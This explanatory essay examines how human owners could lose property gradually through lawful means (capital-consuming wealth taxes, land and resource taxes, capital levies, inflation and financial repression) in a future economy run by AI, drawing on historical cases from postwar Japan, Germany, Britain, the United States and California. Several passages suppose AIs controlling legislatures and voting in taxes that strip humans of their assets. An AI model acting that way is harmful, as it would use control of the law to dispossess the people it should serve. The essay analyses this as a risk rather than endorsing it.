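# Gradual expropriation of humans through taxation, inflation, regulation and voting

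## What it means to lose property by lawful means

Gradual legal expropriation is the loss of property, or of most of its value, through valid laws and official decisions that add up over years and leave the owner without full compensation. It has become a topic in writing about artificial intelligence because of a forecast that, if AI systems come to do nearly all productive labour, most people will earn little from their own. They will live on government payments and as rentiers, people who live on income from assets such as shares, land, bonds and pension rights. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, names stock, patents and real estate as possible sources of human income then, and adds that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

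The dispute is about people who do have assets. Suppose AIs run the firms and much of the administration, under laws inherited from human governments. Some AIs may also own things in their own right. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and go to court, much as corporations do. Conquering armies and racist regimes have stripped whole peoples of their property openly and by force. The worry here is that humans could end up with very little even if the legal order keeps working, nobody seizes the banks, and every land registry still lists the same human names.

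### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Many lawyers and philosophers treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights: to use a thing, to keep others away from it, to collect the income from it, to sell it or give it away, and to have courts and police enforce these rights. In *Property and Business*, the philosopher Bas van der Vossen uses a car to show how each right can be interfered with separately. A thief can take the car, somebody can wrongly stop you from using it, the law can forbid you to sell it, or the government can expropriate it. In the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, the thief violates a claim (others must keep off), the person who blocks your use denies a liberty, and the ban on sale removes a power. Expropriation breaches an immunity, which protects the owner from having someone else unilaterally change or cancel the other rights.

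Human owners would need that immunity most, because a legislature can remove the other rights one at a time without changing who holds the title. If an owner lets a flat for 1,000 a month, the legislature could cap the rent at 300, forbid the flat's sale, or end the use of bailiffs against tenants who refuse to pay. The registry would still list the same owner after any of these changes.

Regulation can take away some of an owner's choices without ending private ownership, and there is no sharp point at which it has taken too many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) uses the example of a building in a historic district. Its owner may run it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not knock it down for a skyscraper, and most people would still call it private property. If public agencies controlled too many of the other decisions as well, the owner would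 be a steward carrying out society's choices rather than an owner.

Some theorists object to the bundle picture and defend what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as full liberal ownership, in which property means the combined rights to use, exclude and sell. Van der Vossen takes a middle position, holding that a particular property right may lack any one of these, but that a society that heavily curtails all of them across the board has abolished property rather than rearranged it. The dispute matters in practice because, if no rights are essential to ownership, an owner left with the title but few of the rights will find it harder to argue that a law conflicts with property at all.

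Enforcement is the right that owners notice least. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, workers occupy a steel factory to keep it running, and the owner calls the police to evict them. The public supplies the force and pays for it, so she needs no strength of her own. Pensioners who own shares rely on the same arrangement. If AIs staffed the courts and registries, human owners would rely on AIs to uphold their property rights.

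### Expropriation and its neighbours

Expropriation means taking an owner's property, or most of its value, without full compensation. It has the same effect on the owner as theft, but the government does it through the law. If the state pays the market price for a house it needs for a railway line, that is a compensated purchase, because the owner loses the house but keeps the wealth. In ordinary taxation, the government takes part of the income or wealth of a broad class of payers and spends it on things that they also use.

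Property can be expropriated without being transferred to anyone. *Beyond Patchwork Protection* (Warchuk, 2025), a think-tank paper on property rights, distinguishes direct expropriation from constructive expropriation, where regulation removes substantially all reasonable uses of a property. It calls for fair compensation in both cases. The threshold of "most of its value" is deliberately lower than "substantially all", because an owner who has lost 60% of a property's value to a regulation may still have some reasonable use left.

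### Dilution

An owner can also keep all their property, and every right over it, and still undergo dilution, which is a fall in their share of total wealth because others' wealth grows faster. The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects this to happen to humans in a peaceful transition, even if they start out owning all the capital. Millidge bases the argument on the decline of the landed aristocracy.

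Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and ran politics. Harvests were fairly predictable and everybody needed land, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly the whole surplus of a tenant farm. Factories changed this because industrialists knew what a site was worth for manufacturing and landlords did not. Landlords also competed for tenants, so rents captured only a small part of the new profits. Landowners could in principle have invested in industry, but most of the growth came from new firms in new sectors, which were hard to pick out in advance, and many of these firms grew by reinvesting their own profits and had little need of an aristocrat's money. Within one or two centuries the aristocracy lost its dominance and became marginal, in many countries without violence.

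Millidge points out that any leak of new wealth to newcomers compounds, even one of 1%. If humans own all 100 units of wealth in an economy that then doubles, and one of the 100 new units goes to AIs, humans hold 199 units of 200, or 99.5%. If the AIs earn the normal return on what they have, and 1% of the gains on human capital leaks to them at every doubling, the human share after *n* doublings is 0.995 to the power *n*. It drops below half at the 139th doubling. With one doubling every fifteen years, roughly today's pace, that takes about two thousand years. Hanson thinks a robot economy might double every month, in which case it takes less than twelve years. A 1% leak is also very small compared with Millidge's guess that incumbents captured less than half of new value in the Industrial Revolution and capture less than half today. With a leak of 50%, the human share shrinks by a quarter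 at each doubling and reaches 1% after sixteen doublings.

Dilution is not expropriation. In the same calculation, human wealth grows by half in each of those sixteen doublings and ends up about 650 times as large as it began. Someone in that position is economically marginal but extremely comfortable, as some heirs of the old nobility are now. The argument also depends on some new wealth escaping human owners. If AIs reliably worked for them, human owners would have expert advice on every new site and firm, and very little might escape them. Still, dilution can make expropriation easier, because a group with 1% of the wealth has relatively little to spend on lawyers and lobbying against a proposal to tax it.

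### Three tests

Almost every law leaves somebody worse off, so it is hard to define which losses count as expropriation, and courts have offered little guidance. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman collected American rulings that look arbitrary side by side. A government that flew military jets low over a person's land had to pay for the harm, but respectable authority held that it owed nothing if the jets flew just outside the boundary and did the same harm. Highway builders who encroached on a foot or two of unused frontage would very likely have to pay, but if a change in traffic flow drastically devalued a business site, the owner might get nothing. In a passage from the 1978 Penn Central case that a Cato Institute publication quotes, the US Supreme Court conceded that it had been unable to develop any "set formula" for deciding when justice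 requires payment.

Physical intrusion is a poor guide, then. Three other questions do better.

The loss from a gradual measure is the cumulative difference between what the owner has and what they would have had without it. A judge who looks at only one year of a small annual charge will underestimate the loss.

Owners who lose property by lawful means may or may not be compensated. Compensation can be cash, but it can also be roads, hospitals or a public pension. Michelman defines an efficient change as one that could win unanimous approval once the gainers had promised the losers enough compensation. So if a measure increases total welfare, the gainers could in principle compensate the losers, and refusing to do so is a decision about who should bear the loss.

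Whether a lawful loss of property is exploitative depends partly on whether the group that bears it can block it. Michelman suggests that compensating people for deliberate public decisions may serve to prevent the many from exploiting a selected few. A majority has much less reason to limit a tax that only other people pay than one it pays itself. The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* adds that a clean dividing line through society makes this worse, and the line between humans and AIs could be very clean. With such a line, members of the larger group can expect one another to join in, and they have less reason to fear that they will be the next target.

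A large, uncompensated loss that falls on people who had no means of stopping it is expropriation, whatever the statute is called. Cases that meet only some of these conditions require judgment.

### Three hard cases

If a wealth tax of 2% a year funds services for everyone, an owner has after thirty years only about 55% of what the same assets would have come to untaxed, but gets much of the money back as services. If the tax covers all wealth, and everyone draws equally on services that are worth what they cost, anyone with below-average wealth gets back more than they pay. The voters who approve the tax also pay it. This is ordinary taxation, but that judgment could change even if the rate didn't. Humans would do very well if AIs held most of the wealth and the money went to hospitals, but badly if a legislature kept the tax and spent the proceeds on power lines for data centres.

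A 60% tax on land held by non-workers is much worse. Suppose the tax applies to rent and investors expect a 5% return. A plot that brings in 10,000 a year is worth 200,000 untaxed, but only 80,000 to an owner who must pay 6,000 of the rent in tax each year. The owner receives nothing in exchange. The statute need not mention humans, because in an economy where only AIs work, "non-workers" covers humans and almost no one else, and AI landowners pay nothing.

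The owner's one way out is to sell the plot to a working AI, which would owe no tax on it and so might pay up to 200,000. The price would depend on how hard the buyers competed, since any price over 80,000 is better for the seller than keeping the land. With many bidders, the owner gets most of the 200,000, and humans as a group stop owning land. If every human sells in the same year, or only a few AIs are buying, the seller's loss approaches the full 120,000. For anyone who keeps the land, the tax is expropriation by all three tests.

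Inflation of 8% a year for people on fixed pensions is the hardest of these cases. Every payment arrives in full and on time, but its purchasing power halves in nine years and falls to about a fifth after twenty. Whether the pensioners were compensated depends on what they expected. If everyone foresaw 8% inflation when they bought their pensions, the sellers had to offer larger payments for the same price, which compensated the buyers in advance. If prices had been stable and the government then let inflation rise, the pensioners get no compensation, and whoever owes the pensions gains what they lose. Pensioners today can vote against inflation, and many state pensions rise with prices. A human minority holding fixed claims in an economy of AIs that could reprice their own contracts at will might have neither protection. A single year of 8% inflation costs these pensioners about 7% of their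 purchasing power and is better called a misfortune. Twenty unexpected years of it, which the authorities could have stopped, would be expropriation, even though no official seized any property.

### Two expectations

Several writers give reasons to doubt that human owners would face measures like the land tax. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, recommends giving AIs legal freedoms so that they pursue their goals openly within a legal framework. He has elsewhere compared humans in such a world to retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and public benefits. He points out that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most do not live in fear of it, because the law protects them. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, likened choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in, where you need the locals to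 respect your property. Others forecast that human owners of capital will grow ever richer, and Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would want all property kept secure.

Critics reply that whoever controls the law can change it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, though fairly hopeful overall, concedes that legal protection lasts only while a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. *The Age of Em* describes a world run by software copies of human brains. In a reply to Hanson about the book, the economist Bryan Caplan says the hope that such minds would leave retired humans alone is much weaker than it looks. Hanson had noted part of this problem in 2009, when he wrote that someone in a democracy deciding how many newcomers to admit might worry that the newcomers could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

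## Taxes that consume capital

Newcomers with a majority could take property by raising an existing tax, without repealing property law. A few countries levy a yearly tax on net wealth, which is what a person owns minus their debts, and nearly every country taxes land, investment income or inheritances in some form. At today's rates, most fortunes still grow. The tax rate at which a fortune stops growing depends on what the owner's assets earn, so a law that treats everyone alike could still ruin only the owners with low returns.

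### When the tax exceeds the income

If an asset returns a fraction *r* of its value each year after inflation, an annual tax of a fraction *w* of its value takes *w*/*r* of the income. A 2% wealth tax takes half the income from an asset that returns 4%, as a 50% income tax would, but a tenth of the income from an asset that returns 20%. When *w* is larger than *r*, the tax is confiscatory because the income doesn't cover it and the owner has to sell part of the asset every year to pay.

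If the government charges the tax at the end of the year, on the asset and the year's return together, the owner's wealth is multiplied by (1 + *r*)(1 − *w*) each year. With a return *r* of 4% and a tax rate *w* of 5%, this comes to 0.988, so the capital shrinks by 1.2% a year and halves in 57 years. If the owner also spends 3% of their wealth a year, the capital shrinks by about 4.2% a year and halves in roughly 16 years. If they instead start with 100 and spend a fixed 3 every year, the money runs out in the 28th year. Without the tax, the return would cover that spending indefinitely.

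A surgeon can use her salary to replace capital that the tax consumes, but a rentier with the same portfolio has no salary to draw on. High inflation increases the loss wherever the law taxes gains that only reflect higher prices. Courts in a few countries have capped taxes of this kind, and a government that expects to last has a reason to leave people with something it can tax in later years.

### One rate, two returns

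Suppose that firms owned and run by AIs earn 20% a year on their wealth, humans earn 4%, and everyone pays the same 10% annual wealth tax. After tax, the AI firms' wealth grows by 8% a year (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08), while human wealth shrinks by 6.4% (1.04 × 0.90 = 0.936). After twenty years, humans have about 27% of what they started with, even if they spent none of it. The wealth tax is equivalent to an income tax of 60% on the AI firms and 260% on humans.

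The tax reduces human wealth but doesn't change the human share of the total. If both groups start with 100, humans end with 27 and the other group with 466, so the human share falls from half to 5.4%. Without the tax, they would have ended with 219 and 3,834, and the human share would still have been 5.4%, because the tax scales both fortunes down by the same factor. The fall in the share comes entirely from dilution, but the tax determines whether humans end up about twice as rich as before or lose almost three-quarters of their money.

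The 27% figure assumes that humans get none of the tax revenue back. By the twentieth year, about 95% of the revenue comes from the AI firms, so splitting it evenly between the two groups would make humans much richer.

One objection is that humans need not settle for 4%. They could buy index funds, which hold shares in every listed company in proportion to its size, and earn what the AI firms earn. If that works, the example fails, because human wealth would also grow by 8% a year after tax. Its owners could then spend several per cent of it each year without shrinking it.

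That works only if the fast-growing firms are listed on the stock market, and many may not be. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that a growing share of firms' value comes from secret technology. Small investors can't judge what this technology is worth, so they offer less for a share than a large investor who can afford to investigate.

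The reply also assumes that people own wealth they can put in a fund. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. Among the poorer half of the population, about half of all wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to profit from automation. Under a 10% wealth tax, an owner needs a return of 11.1% to keep their wealth from shrinking. Someone with half their money in a house returning 4% and half in a fund returning 20% earns 12%, so after the tax their wealth grows by 0.8% a year, before living expenses.

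None of this is inevitable. Listed companies can own stakes in private ones, and the essay suggests that AI might make it cheaper to value secretive firms or to pool small savings. A government that wanted people to share in the returns could make it harder for large firms to stay private. So the index-fund reply is good advice for anyone who has savings, but it works as a general defence only if regulators help.

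### Why the present owner pays a land tax

A yearly tax on the value of land lowers its price. A buyer who wants a return of *r* will pay the price *P* at which the rent *R*, minus a yearly tax of *tP*, equals *rP*, so *P* = *R*/(*r* + *t*). The plot in the earlier example brings in 10,000 a year and is worth 200,000 untaxed to a buyer who wants 5%. If the government announces a yearly tax of 5% of the land's value, the price falls to 100,000, and at 15% it falls to 50,000. The 60% tax on rent, which cut the price to 80,000, is equivalent to a tax of 7.5% on the land's value.

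Economists call this capitalisation, because the market converts all the future tax payments into one fall in price. Whoever owns the plot on the day of the announcement loses 100,000. The next buyer pays 100,000, collects 10,000 a year in rent, pays 5,000 of it in tax and keeps 5,000, which is the 5% return they wanted. The lower purchase price fully compensates them for the tax. The price can also fall before the tax becomes law. If buyers think the 5% tax has an even chance of passing, the plot will sell for about 150,000 until the vote.

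A tax set as a percentage of market value can't push the price to zero, because the bill falls with the price. But if a fixed charge per hectare is higher than the rent, Trammell and Patel point out, nobody will want to own the land, and the owner would have to pay someone to take it.

A tax on land value threatens people who live on their own land when other users would pay more for it. Suppose a family's plot is worth 10,000 a year to them as a place to live, but a data-centre operator would pay 100,000 a year for it. At a 5% rate of return, the untaxed plot would sell for 2 million, and the family could ignore the offer and stay. An annual 5% tax on the plot's price lowers that price to 1 million, and the family owes 50,000 a year in cash on land that earns them none. If they sell and there is cheaper land elsewhere, they can move there and be rich. But if AIs would pay as much for every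 plot, the family has to rent a similar one for 100,000 a year, while the 1 million from the sale yields only 50,000. Without the tax, they could have sold for 2 million, which would have yielded the full 100,000.

Taxes on energy and materials raise the same problem, because a person can sell shares but can't do without food. Suppose the food, heat and transport that one person needs take 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the government taxes each kilowatt-hour at 1 unit of currency. Everyone then owes 20,000 a year, which is all the income from a fortune of 400,000 that earns 5%. An AI firm pays the same rate but can easily afford it if each kilowatt-hour earns it 5. Some people in online discussions have imagined AIs voting for land taxes, or even taxes on atoms, that no human could pay. Paying the revenue back in equal sums to every person would undo most of the harm, but someone in government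 would have to want to do it.

Trammell and Patel estimate that resources currently account for around 5% of world income, or rather more if urban land is counted, and taxes on resources can't raise more than that. While the share stays this low, anyone with an average amount of capital could pay even a severe resource tax. They expect the share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, which they think may take a long time.

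### Levies, death duties and the 98% rate

Governments have taxed private wealth at rates this high before, and Japan went furthest. In November 1945 the American-led occupation ordered the Japanese government to tax wartime profits, according to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*. A year later the Japanese parliament passed a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth. Its rates began at 25% on personal assets above ¥100,000 and reached 90% at ¥15 million, according to a University of Pittsburgh history of the occupation. Mitsui Takanaga, a member of one of the great business families, declared ¥47 million and owed 87% of it. The levy ended those families' financial control of their conglomerates.

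O'Donovan (2021) reports in *One-off wealth taxes* that the Japanese levy fell mainly on the richest 2% or 3% and raised over 10% of national income in the year of collection. To deter cheating, the government could buy any asset at the value its owner had declared. Parliament passed the levy into law under strong pressure from the occupiers, and the people who paid it did not have the votes to stop it.

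West Germany's 1952 levy, the *Lastenausgleich* or "equalisation of burdens", had a headline rate that looks nearly as bad. Owners owed 50% of what they had held on 21 June 1948, the day after the new currency arrived. But they had thirty years to pay, so they owed 1.67% of the 1948 value a year before interest. On assets yielding 4%, that initially took about two-fifths of the income, and the share fell each year as incomes grew and the instalments did not. Most owners could pay out of income and keep the asset, so by the test of *w* against *r*, a 50% levy over thirty years is gentler than a 5% tax every year. Receipts fell from over 2.3% of GDP at first to under 1% by the early 1960s. The money went to people who had lost property in the war, to refugees and to social housing.

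O’Donovan gives figures for other levies of the period that vary just as widely:

| Levy | Rate on net wealth | Time to pay | Yield as a share of one year's national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946–47 | 25% to 90% | about a year | over 10% |
| West Germany, 1952 | 50% | 30 years | 71.4% |
| France, 1945 | 3% to 20% | 4 years | 4.7% |
| Austria, 1948 | 1.5% a year on 1948 wealth | 8 to 22 years | 3.4% |

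Wholesale prices in France rose by at least 50% a year from 1945 to 1948. Inflation helped taxpayers in this case, because the tax was a fixed sum and the instalments lost most of their value before they were due.

Governments also repeat one-time levies. Italy taxed capital after the First World War and again in 1937 to pay for rearmament, and Finland taxed it twice in the 1940s. A 20% levy repeated every five years has the same effect as a wealth tax of about 4.4% a year. The second levy is much easier to run than the first because the tax office has already valued everybody's property.

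Britain introduced estate duty, a tax on property left at death, in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. The top rate rose to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. For a family that passes on its land every thirty years, 8% at each death is equivalent to an annual wealth tax of just under 0.3%, 40% to about 1.7%, and 80% to about 5.2%. That last rate is well above what farmland usually earned in rent. The tenth Duke of Devonshire died in 1950, a few months too early for a gift to his son to escape the duty, and the family owed 80%. They gave up Hardwick Hall, an Elizabethan house, and sold land and works of art.

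Estate duty was only one of the great estates' troubles. Cheap imported grain had cut farm rents since the 1870s, and many heirs died in the First World War. Families could avoid much of the duty by giving property away early, and farmland qualified for reduced rates. Still, many estates broke up, and owners demolished hundreds of country houses after 1945. The top rate of duty took 55 years to rise from 8% to 80%, so no single budget broke up the estates, and each increase probably looked like an adjustment to a familiar tax.

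In the 1970s Britain also taxed investment income at up to 98%, through an 83% top rate of income tax and a 15% surcharge. An owner who paid that rate on a 5% yield kept 0.1% of the asset's value each year, as if under a 4.9% wealth tax. The tax did not quite consume capital in nominal terms, but it did after inflation. A special charge had raised the top marginal rate even higher, to about 136%, for the tax year 1967–68. In response, wealthy people moved from assets that paid dividends to assets that rose in price, since capital gains were taxed at 30%, and some emigrated. Owners were also able to wait for a change of government, and after the 1979 election Margaret Thatcher's government cut the top rate to 60% that year and later abolished the surcharge.

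### Which obstacles would protect humans

In theory a capital levy is close to an ideal tax. If it comes as a surprise and nobody expects another, owners can do nothing to reduce it, so it doesn't discourage them from saving or investing. But a democracy can't easily impose a levy by surprise. Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) found that most levies had failed. Long debate gave owners time to move their money and organise against the tax. After the First World War, capital fled from Germany and Austria, the Czechoslovak levy raised about half of what the government had expected, and in Hungary large landowners joined with small farmers to get the levy repealed. Eichengreen concluded that a levy could succeed only in a case like occupied Japan, where outsiders had suppressed much of the democratic process.

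This became the standard view. In a blog post that relied on Eichengreen, the IMF (2013) wrote that capital levies "have rarely raised much revenue". But the evidence for this view is rather thin. O'Donovan points out that Japan was the only post-1945 case Eichengreen examined, and that many of the European levies he left out raised much more than those of the 1920s and met less hostility. West Germany's levy came out of long bargaining in an elected parliament. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of the French levy of 1945, also calls Eichengreen's review "very partial".

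Capital levies can therefore work in democracies. Capital controls helped most after 1945, because they kept owners from moving money abroad. Governments also backdated the valuation, so moving assets after the announcement didn't reduce the levy. Human owners in an economy run by AIs would need to know which of Eichengreen's obstacles would still hinder tax collection.

Delay looks like a weak safeguard against these taxes. A tax office staffed by AIs could value every asset in the country and send out the bills within days. Much of the delay in a parliament comes from disagreement rather than paperwork, and AIs may disagree too. But West Germany dealt with this by basing its levy on a valuation date four years before the levy passed.

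Flight would protect some owners better than others. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all the earnings into the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If capital earns 100%, it takes one year. Factories that need no workers can also be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. But many wealth taxes follow the owner's residence, so a human has to move to escape one, and land can't be moved. Competing governments might well welcome human savers, at least while the savers' money is worth attracting, but moving wouldn't help savers escape a single worldwide tax.

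Owners' political power defeated the Hungarian levy, and humans would have less of that power as their share of wealth shrank. AI firms might help them, because these firms would lose half their income to a 10% wealth tax and would probably lobby against it. Humans would lose that help if the tax exempted "productive capital" or, like the land tax on non-workers, spared the AIs in some other way.

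### A tax meant to protect people without capital

Trammell and Patel want a heavy tax on capital to benefit ordinary people. Until now, they argue, inequality from saving has corrected itself, because extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. As capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Once machines can replace workers completely, this correction stops, and whoever starts out richest, saves the most and earns the best returns ends up with almost everything. They see a global tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, as essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be global because capital would otherwise leave, and progressive because a flat tax would only slow the concentration of wealth.

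In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that workers would pay for such a tax. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, firms must earn 8% on a machine before anyone will finance it. They therefore buy fewer machines, so workers produce and earn less. A worldwide agreement stops capital from moving abroad, but savers can still spend their money instead of investing it. Albrecht added that the essay's forecast holds only if capital is abundant and responds quickly, but its remedy works only if capital responds slowly.

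This argument is strong for the next few decades, though it depends on how sensitive savers are to returns. It applies less to a world in which hardly anyone earns a wage, because there would be few wages for the tax to reduce. Albrecht doubts that the economy will ever reach that point.

Both essays treat the tax as something a government would use on people's behalf, but a government could also use it to expropriate them. To run the tax, governments would need a register of every asset on earth, a yearly valuation and an agreement that leaves no havens. These would deny owners roughly the same means of escape that they have lacked whenever a levy succeeded. A later legislature would then only have to change the rates or the exemptions to turn the tax against them.

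Higher tax rates on larger fortunes wouldn't necessarily spare humans either, because their effect depends on who counts as a taxpayer. If a trillion AI copies had wealth of 1,000 each and eight billion humans had 50,000 each, the AIs would hold more than twice as much as the humans in total. But each human would be richer than each copy, so if every copy counted as a taxpayer, a tax that exempts the first 10,000 of each taxpayer's wealth would fall entirely on humans.

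Trammell and Patel think redistribution will get easier partly because people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than income from work. When AIs do the work and humans live on dividends, that attitude could become an argument for taxing humans. They also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, which they describe as a somewhat clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level, and note that a government need not present it as a tax. They have the largest fortunes in mind, but if the rule applied to a human family trying to preserve its capital in a fast-growing economy, it would force the family to run that capital down.

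But without such a tax, people who start with no capital may never get any. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. For them, the risk that a future legislature will abuse the tax is a more distant concern than having no income. The owners with the most to lose from the tax are a minority even among humans.

### California's billionaire tax

California voted on a wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion, mainly to pay for healthcare. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*, it excluded real property and certain pensions and retirement accounts. A healthcare workers' union sponsored the measure and expected it to raise $100 billion. For an owner earning 5% a year, the tax would have taken about one year's return, which is far from confiscatory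 unless the state imposed it repeatedly.

Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The $378 million was less than 0.4% of what the union hoped to collect. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state teachers' union also opposed the tax, so money was not the only reason for the result. But a couple of hundred billionaires can organise a campaign of that size far more easily than millions of people with modest savings, because each of those people would rather somebody else paid for it.

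Some of the owners had left before the vote. Economists at the Hoover Institution counted six billionaires who publicly left the state before 1 January 2026, the date that fixed who would owe the tax. They took $536 billion, nearly 30% of the wealth that California could have taxed. Joshua Rauh, one of the economists, expected the tax to leave the state worse off once the loss of the leavers' income tax was counted. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimates that even if every billionaire left for good, the lost income tax would take 25 years to cancel out the $100 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Emmanuel Saez had advised the campaign without pay. Leaving was easy because Florida, Texas and Nevada are a short flight away and let newcomers in.

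The cut-off date, ten months before the vote, was also the tax's main legal weakness. A legal commentary published by Mondaq notes that American courts have long been more tolerant of backdated changes to an old tax than of a new tax that is backdated. *Constitutional Flaws of California’s Proposed Wealth Tax* (2026), published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposed the measure, called the date "fatally flawed". Courts never had to decide whether it was legal. If the critics are right, American law forbids the backdating that made the French and German levies hard to escape, and owners can count on some warning of a new tax.

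Californians still supported some taxes on the rich. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), on the same day they extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. An income tax and a wealth tax can take the same amount from someone who lives on investments, but voters evidently see them differently.

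California voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires contributed $159 million to the campaign for it. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that the campaign advertised the measure as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. Very rich owners thus won protection for their assets by backing a ban that also covers small owners. State legislators can't override the ban, but voters can repeal it at any later election, and the union plans to try again in 2028.

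## Inflation and claims fixed in money

Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on bonds and bank accounts, but these assets can still lose most of their real value if prices rise. Inflation erodes nominal claims, which are rights to a fixed sum of money, such as bonds, bank deposits and fixed pensions. If prices rise by a fraction π each year, the real value of a sum due in *n* years is 1/(1 + π)^*n* of its face value. At 10% inflation, a payment due in ten years will buy 39% of what the same sum buys today. At 3%, which few people would call a crisis, a payment due in fifty years will buy 23%.

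The debtor gains what the creditor loses. Suppose a firm borrows 100,000 for ten years and the prices of its goods rise by 10% a year, like all other prices. When the loan falls due, the firm can raise the 100,000 by selling only 39% as many goods as it would have needed to sell on the day it borrowed. It repays every unit it owes, so the lender has no grounds to sue for breach of contract. The largest debtor in most countries is the government, which also has considerable influence over inflation. Many ordinary families gain too, because they have fixed-rate mortgages.

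### Why lenders don't always lose

Lenders who expect inflation charge for it. A lender who wants a real return of 2% and expects 10% inflation will ask for 12.2% interest (1.02 × 1.10 = 1.122), and will earn that 2% if the forecast is right. Lenders lose when inflation is higher than they forecast, and they lose most when the rate is fixed for a long time. Someone whose loan falls due next year can soon ask for a better rate, but a pensioner with a fixed income for life can't. Lenders can also lose to inflation they expect, if the law leaves them nowhere better to put their money.

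Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2021), in *Inflating Away the Public Debt*, estimated how much the United States could reduce the real value of its debt through inflation alone. They combined the repayment dates of privately held government debt with the prices of options that pay out when inflation is high or low. In 2017, these prices implied a probability of almost 95% that inflation would reduce the debt's real value by less than 3% of GDP. Most of the debt was due within a few years, and investors thought sustained high inflation was unlikely in that time.

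Under a permanent rise in inflation, adding a ban on alternatives increased bondholders' losses from 2.3% of GDP to 18.7%. In this version, the government repays its bonds with central bank balances that earn no interest and that the holders must keep for ten years, which in effect turns short loans into ten-year loans after the lenders have made them.

### From thin coins to captive savers

Rulers who paid in silver could debase the coinage. A mint could melt down 100 coins, add copper and strike 150 with the same face value. The ruler spent the extra 50, prices rose as traders noticed, and anyone owed 100 coins got 100 coins with a third less silver. In the 1540s, Henry VIII's mints cut the silver in English coins from 92.5% to about a third.

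Central banks create money by crediting accounts, often to buy government bonds, and commercial banks create deposits when they lend. Prices rise when spending grows faster than the supply of goods. Creating money doesn't always raise prices much, and they rose slowly in rich countries for a decade after 2008 despite enormous bond purchases by central banks. If AIs doubled output every year and total spending stayed the same, prices would roughly halve each year, and people with fixed pensions would grow rich. A central bank with a 2% inflation target would have to create enough money to stop prices from falling, and the benefit would go largely to whoever received the new money.

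Financial repression is a set of rules that hold interest rates below inflation and steer savers into government debt. Economists coined the term in 1973 and applied it mainly to poorer countries, but *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) shows that rich countries practised it for decades after 1945.

The government first caps interest rates. From 1942 the US Federal Reserve held yields on government debt between 0.375% for the shortest bills and 2.5% for the longest bonds. Regulation Q barred banks from paying interest on current accounts and capped it on savings accounts. The government then creates buyers for its debt by requiring banks to keep large reserves and pension funds to hold government bonds, or by taxing trade in shares. It uses capital controls to stop savers from moving their money abroad. The United States also banned private holdings of gold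 from 1933 to the end of 1974.

Once these rules are in place, savers lose purchasing power whenever inflation exceeds the permitted interest rate. American consumer prices rose by an average of 7.1% a year in the fiscal years 1947 to 1951, according to *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (Acalin and Ball, 2023). Someone who earned 2.5% a year and reinvested all of it lost about a fifth of their purchasing power over those five years, although the government never missed a payment.

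Officials knew what they were doing. In 1951 the US Treasury offered investors a quarter of a percentage point more interest if they exchanged bonds they could sell at any time for 29.5-year bonds they could not sell. William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official who soon became chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Fed's policy committee that some people would think this "a trick issue", and added, "It is." In 1940 John Maynard Keynes had called inflation "a mighty tax gatherer", though he preferred a capital levy and doubted that Britain would adopt one. Reinhart and Sbrancia point out that repression has the political advantage of being hard for most voters to see.

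Some of these methods came back after the 2008 financial crisis. Spain's social security reserve fund had half its money in Spanish government bonds in 2007 and 97.5% by 2012. In 2010 Spain also doubled the deposit guarantee fund contributions of banks that offered savers more than an official rate. Governments usually present such rules as making banks and pensions safer, and some of the rules probably do.

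### What governments saved after 1945

Reinhart and Sbrancia studied twelve countries from 1945 to 1980, with shorter periods for a few. Seven had built up large debts in the war (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Australia) and five had not (Sweden, Ireland, India, South Africa and Argentina). For each year, they calculated the average interest rate on a government's debts, weighted by the size of each debt, and adjusted it for inflation. If the result was negative, they called the year a liquidation year, because the debt shrank in real terms even if the government repaid none of it. They also estimated how much governments saved, assuming that lenders in a free market would have earned a real return of 1% to 3%.

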